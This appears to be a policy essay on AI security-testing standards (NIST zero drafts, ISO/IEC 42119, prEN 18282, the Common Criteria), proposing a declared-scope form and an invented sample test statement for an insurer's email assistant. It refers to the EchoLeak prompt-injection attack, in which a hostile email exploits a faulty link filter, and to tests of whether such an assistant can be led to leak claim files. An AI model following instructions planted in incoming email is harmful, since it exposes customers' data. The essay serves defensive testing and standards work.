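Formal standards take years, and the committees that write them seldom include everyone affected. In March 2025, NIST began a pilot project to help with both problems by writing "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it hands over for others to finish. NIST asks which topics matter most, publishes an outline, collects comments, publishes a full draft and revises it. It then submits the result to INCITS/AI, an industry-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the AI subcommittee run jointly by the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft and SC 42 accepts it, the usual negotiations begin, and NIST expects to be one of many participants.

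According to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, NIST proposed four topics and took up two. One of the other two would have mapped the concepts and terms for AI systems. A possible scope was to clarify the "AI stack", meaning the layers of technology used to build an application and who is responsible for what in each. That is almost exactly the shared list of names that testers lack. NIST may return to the topic if the project continues beyond the pilot.

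The more advanced of the two drafts concerns public documentation. NIST originally described the topic as documentation of "system and data characteristics", but its *Extended Outline* (September 2025) changed this to documentation of datasets and models. The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026), defines a model as only its architecture and parameters. A filter that checks the model's output therefore doesn't count as part of the model, even if the developer always ships the two together. Amironesei and Dunietz say they found no principled basis for including some such components and leaving out others. They left whole systems to future work because documentation practices at that level are less mature.

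The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, had objected to this when it commented on the outline. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* summarises its argument that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact. CDT also listed several research frameworks for documenting systems, which weakens the claim that there was nothing to build on. It wanted NIST at least to say that systems would come later, and the July draft does.

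NIST seems right that there is no natural line between a model and its surroundings. That is a reason to require each developer to state where it has drawn the line. Developers could do this on a shared form without all having to draw the line in the same place. Amironesei and Dunietz come close to this when they suggest that developers who document extra components could adapt the same templates.

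The draft on testing is further behind. On 30 July 2026, it was still the outline that NIST had published a year earlier. NIST's *Outline* (2025) notes that some uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with one another and with usage in other fields, and it proposes definitions that would help with contracts:

- Evaluation is the general term for determining how far something meets stated criteria.
- Testing is one way to evaluate, and means measuring defined characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure.
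- Verification asks whether a product meets its specification.
- Validation asks whether it meets the needs of a particular use.

Under these definitions, sending 50 copies of a fixed email to the insurer's assistant is a test. Having an expert extract a claim file by any means is an evaluation, but arguably not a test, because another expert would do it differently. A supplier can verify that its software blocks every address not recorded in a claim file, but only someone who knows how the insurer works can validate that this rule is enough to protect customers.

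However, the outline won't settle the minimum. NIST considers methods too unsettled for a standard to prescribe them. Its separate TEVV-Athlon draft, which closed for comment on 6 October, helps each organisation design its own assessment. NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks, open for comment until 18 December, is also meant to supply a common language. Testers could use it to name the attacks they tried, but they would still need names for the parts of the system they attacked.

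### NIST's AI Consortium

NIST also runs a membership body where industry, academia and government can work on drafts together. It started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and gave it a broader purpose that includes promoting American AI technology.

One of its six task groups works on the zero draft for testing. Another is writing "documentation cards", which are standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and the testing itself. The work on these cards may be the most promising current effort for anyone who wants a common scope form, because it covers whole systems, which the public documentation draft leaves out. To join, an organisation needs relevant technical capability and must sign a research agreement with NIST. A large developer can easily spare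 someone for this, but the insurer probably can't, and its customers are even less likely to have a say.

### The international and European standards

At the international level, one relevant standard is finished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), known as TS 42119-2, explains how to apply an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. It uses the risks of a system to choose suitable tests for "AI systems and their components", so it belongs with the threat-led approach rather than naming one test object. It took five years to produce, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'*. (It also costs about €212 to read, which is nothing to a large company but may put off a student writing a free testing tool.)

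Later parts will build on it. ETRI, the South Korean research institute that led the work, names part 7 on red teaming and part 8 on the quality of systems that generate text from prompts. The planned scope of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* includes definitions, methods for planning and running an exercise, and procedures for reporting the findings. Part 7 could therefore settle what red teaming means and what a red team has to disclose. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025, but the German standards body DIN still listed it as an early work item in late August 2026. If part 7 took as long as part 2, it would appear in 2030.

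The European draft, prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence*), is closer to having legal force. It is meant to help providers of high-risk systems meet the security duties in Article 15 of the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, sent it out for national comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date on its public record. The record now gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. Providers that follow the standard will be legally presumed to comply only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal.

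The draft's structure already covers much of what a scope statement needs. It has clauses on the system's scope and operating context, the assets to protect, the attacker's assumed knowledge, the points in the life cycle that trigger testing, and the acceptance criteria. It also has separate clauses on testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and combined attacks. A provider may replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable if it justifies the alternative in its technical documentation.

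The draft's main gap is that it deliberately covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves ordinary software and infrastructure to other standards. In EchoLeak, the draft would have covered the hostile email, but other standards would have had to cover the faulty link filter and the Teams service. A provider could assign the draft to one team and the other standards to another, with neither tracing the whole attack.

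| Document | What it could settle | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's documentation draft | How to describe datasets and models | Full draft July 2026; comments closed 16 September |
| NIST's testing draft | Terms and a general process | Still an outline on 30 July 2026 |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | Names for attacks | Draft of 9 November 2026; comments close 18 December |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | How to choose tests by risk | Published November 2025 |
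| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | What red teaming means and how to report it | Early work item in late August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Security of high-risk systems under EU law | Out for comment from 7 May 2026; publication listed for January 2027 |

### Whether standards are moving towards whole systems

Jeon Jonghong of ETRI concluded in a 2026 survey that the focus of standards is moving from models towards whole systems and their life cycles. If so, this shift may already be resolving part of the disagreement about scope.

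The titles and stated scopes mostly support him. TS 42119-2 covers systems and their components, prEN 18282 covers systems over their life cycle, and the red-teaming project is meant to apply to all types of AI system. ETSI has moved in the same direction, from its 2024 report on testing models to a 2025 standard that requires tests of models, applications and systems.

Other documents fit less well. NIST's documentation project moved in the opposite direction, from systems to datasets and models. The EU's Article 55 regulates models themselves. CEN-CENELEC's document has "AI Systems" in its title, but its list of technical problems is much the same as Article 15's. Nearly all of them concern the data or the model, and the list omits ordinary software faults that let a model's mistake through.

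Jeon knows the field from the inside, but one of the clearest examples of the trend is TS 42119-2, which he led the work on, according to Asia Business Daily. His finding looks right about what standards bodies now say they cover, but less certain about what a tester following their standards would examine. Even if standards moved entirely to systems, it would still be unclear where a system ends, the question NIST couldn't answer.

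### What the Common Criteria got right and wrong

Buyers of ordinary software had a similar problem in the 1990s, and several governments responded with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products (ISO/IEC 15408). It doesn't prescribe one test object. Instead, it works roughly as follows:

1. The developer declares a "target of evaluation", which is the product, or the part of it, that the evaluators will examine.
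2. In a document called a security target, the developer lists the threats, the security functions that counter them, and its assumptions about how customers will use the product.
3. An approved laboratory checks the product against that document.
4. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

Groups of users, often government departments, can also write a "protection profile", a shared set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. A developer can then claim that its product meets the profile, and a buyer can compare it with other products whose developers claim the same.

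Much of this worked. About 30 countries have agreed to recognise the certificates, so a developer doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in each one. A buyer can look up exactly which version and functions the laboratory examined, which is more than the insurer can usually learn about an AI product.

The best-known criticism concerns Windows 2000, which received a certificate at level 4 of 7 in 2002. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that the profile behind the certificate assumed that users weren't hostile and required protection only against casual or accidental attempts to break in. Many Windows computers were connected to the internet, where that assumption didn't hold. Nobody had hidden the assumption, but buyers were more likely to notice the level than to read the profile. The level also measured how thoroughly the laboratory had checked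 the developer's claims, not how hard the product was to attack.

Evaluations were also slow and expensive. Each certificate applied to one version of a product, so after an update customers might have to choose between the certified version and the patched one. The problem would be worse for an AI application that changes every few weeks.

The countries in the arrangement changed its rules in 2014. They now recognise each other's certificates only at the two lowest levels, unless the product was evaluated against a profile that governments, companies and laboratories wrote together. In effect, they concluded that letting developers declare their own scope was not enough without a shared minimum.

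NIST's documentation draft has a similar mechanism, also called a profile, for extending its templates and requirements. In the draft, Amironesei and Dunietz include default profiles for datasets and models. Someone could write another for assistants that read email from strangers.

### One object, a list of layers or a declared scope

The simplest agreement would be for everyone to test the same thing, but any single choice would leave gaps. If everyone tested the finished application, customers could compare products and regulators could easily check whether a company had complied, but the developer of an open-weight model has no single application to test. If everyone tested the model, a product like Microsoft's Copilot could pass with the faulty link filter that the EchoLeak attack exploited still in place. Under either rule, companies would have an incentive to move risky functions just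 outside what had to be tested.

Requiring tests of a fixed list of layers would leave fewer gaps, but it would also cost the most, and some companies couldn't comply. The insurer can't examine its base model's pretraining data, so it would have to write "not applicable" or attach a supplier's certificate it can't check. The layers would also need agreed names, which don't exist yet. A fault between two layers or two agents might not fall within any layer on the list, as when the three protected agents together leaked applicants' data.

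The third option is to let each organisation choose what it tests but require it to declare the choice in a standard form. This works for an application, an open-weight model or a dataset. It adds little to the cost of testing, academics can see which conditions they would have to reproduce, and regulators can punish a false declaration even where they can't say how secure a product should be. The form could use the roles in ETSI's EN 304 223.

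A scope statement has the same weakness that Windows 2000 exposed, because a company could declare a tiny scope and then advertise that its assistant had "passed independent security testing". It therefore needs two further rules. Any public claim about the result should name the test object and the most important exclusion. For uses where the likely harm is clear, a profile should set the minimum scope.

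For assistants that read text from outsiders and can send data, the evidence supports a fairly short testing profile. Testers would attack the compressed and fine-tuned version that will actually run, adapt their attacks to it, repeat each attack, and send forged requests directly to the software that controls access. They would also test with the filters off, in line with CSET's proposal to compare guarded and unguarded versions of a model. Agreeing on numbers is the hard part, because 3,000 attempts might seem modest to an academic group but not to a small company paying for testing by the day.

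### A sample statement for the insurer's assistant

The statement below is an illustration. The assistant, the dates and all the results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test object | The claims assistant, from incoming email to outgoing reply |
| Dates and testers | 2–27 November 2026; an outside firm, paid by the insurer |
| Version | Application release 4.2; model fine-tuned on 23 October 2026 and compressed to 4 bits; hashes recorded for the model, adapter, system prompt and policy file |
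| Configuration | Live settings and permissions, with invented customers and a test mailbox; image loading and memory off; may send a claim file only to an address recorded in that file |
| Layers tested | Application: full route. Trained model: response to hidden instructions only. Training data: all 18,400 fine-tuning letters compared with payment records. Learning algorithm and files: signatures and hashes checked; training code not reviewed |
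| Testers' access | Weights, system prompt, logs and the source code of the sending software; no access to the base model's training data or code |
| Attackers assumed | A stranger who can send email and knows the base model; a contractor who can alter fine-tuning letters; an impostor who uploads a false model file |
| Attempt budget | 60 hostile emails written for this assistant, each sent 50 times with the mail filter on and 50 times with it off; 400 forged requests |
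| Rule for a pass | No claim file reaches an address that isn't recorded in it |
| Result | With the filter on: no file sent in 3,000 attempts. With it off: no file sent in 3,000 attempts, but the model drafted a forbidden message in 420 (14 percent). No forged request succeeded. No letter disagreed with the payment records |
| Exclusions | Flooding of the inbox; pretraining data; backdoors with a secret trigger; staff who approve unusual replies; messages from other companies' agents |
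| Changes that void the result | New model, fine-tuning or compression: the email results. New tool, data source or permission: the email results and the forged requests. New sending rules or software: the same. Everything lapses on 1 June 2027 |

If the 3,000 attempts with the filter on were independent, seeing no leaks would make a true leak rate above about 0.1 percent unlikely (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the testers wrote only 60 different emails and sent each one 50 times. If an email tends to work either every time or never, the repeats add little information, and 60 failures are still compatible with about 5 percent of similar emails succeeding (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). The form should therefore ask for the number of different attacks as well as the number of attempts.

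NIST warns that people who receive test results must understand that many are only probabilities, and that this matters most when one organisation passes them to another. Reporting only "no leaks" would not show whether the probability of a leak was 0.1 or 5 percent.

The 14 percent is also worth disclosing, although it didn't affect the pass. From it, the insurer can see that it is relying heavily on the rule in the sending software and should be very careful about relaxing that rule. The profile should require this kind of figure because a supplier might prefer to leave it out.

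The exclusions are likely to cause the most argument. Salespeople would rather not list "backdoors with a secret trigger" as an exclusion in anything a customer might read. But no available test can rule out such backdoors, so a vendor could not honestly omit the entry. If everyone used the same form, a competitor with the same base model would have to include it too.

The statement doesn't reveal the text of any hostile email. The insurer could keep all 60 secret and publish only a hash of the file containing them. If a regulator or a research group under a confidentiality agreement later asked to see the emails, a matching hash would show that the insurer hadn't replaced them with more impressive ones. Outsiders couldn't repeat the test without access to the assistant, but they could check that the insurer had described it correctly.

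### Where agreement could start

The form is probably the easiest part to agree on, and it can be used before there is an international standard. The consortium's documentation cards could include these entries now. If they proved useful, NIST could add them to its testing draft, and the working group on ISO/IEC 42119-7 could adopt them under its reporting heading. European providers of high-risk systems will have to record much of the same information if prEN 18282 passes in roughly its present form.

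Each group could also require the form from people it already has some power over. Government departments could ask for a completed form with every AI product they buy, which would need only a line in the tender and no new law. Conferences could ask for one with every paper on attacks, so that researchers who assume the attacker controls the training run have to say so where readers will see it. A small insurer couldn't force a large developer to fill in the insurer's own form, but it would have a better chance of getting one that the developer had already completed for a government.

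NIST could help establish common names by taking up the topic it left aside. Until then, a scope statement can use plain descriptions such as "the software that sends replies", which are less ambiguous than "the application layer".

Agreeing on minimum coverage will take longest, because it determines who pays. The Common Criteria countries agreed on it one product type at a time, and AI assistants vary more than firewalls do. A first profile for assistants that read email and send files would cover the insurer but not a hospital whose model reads X-rays. The people who know enough to write a profile for that model have probably never heard of SC 42.
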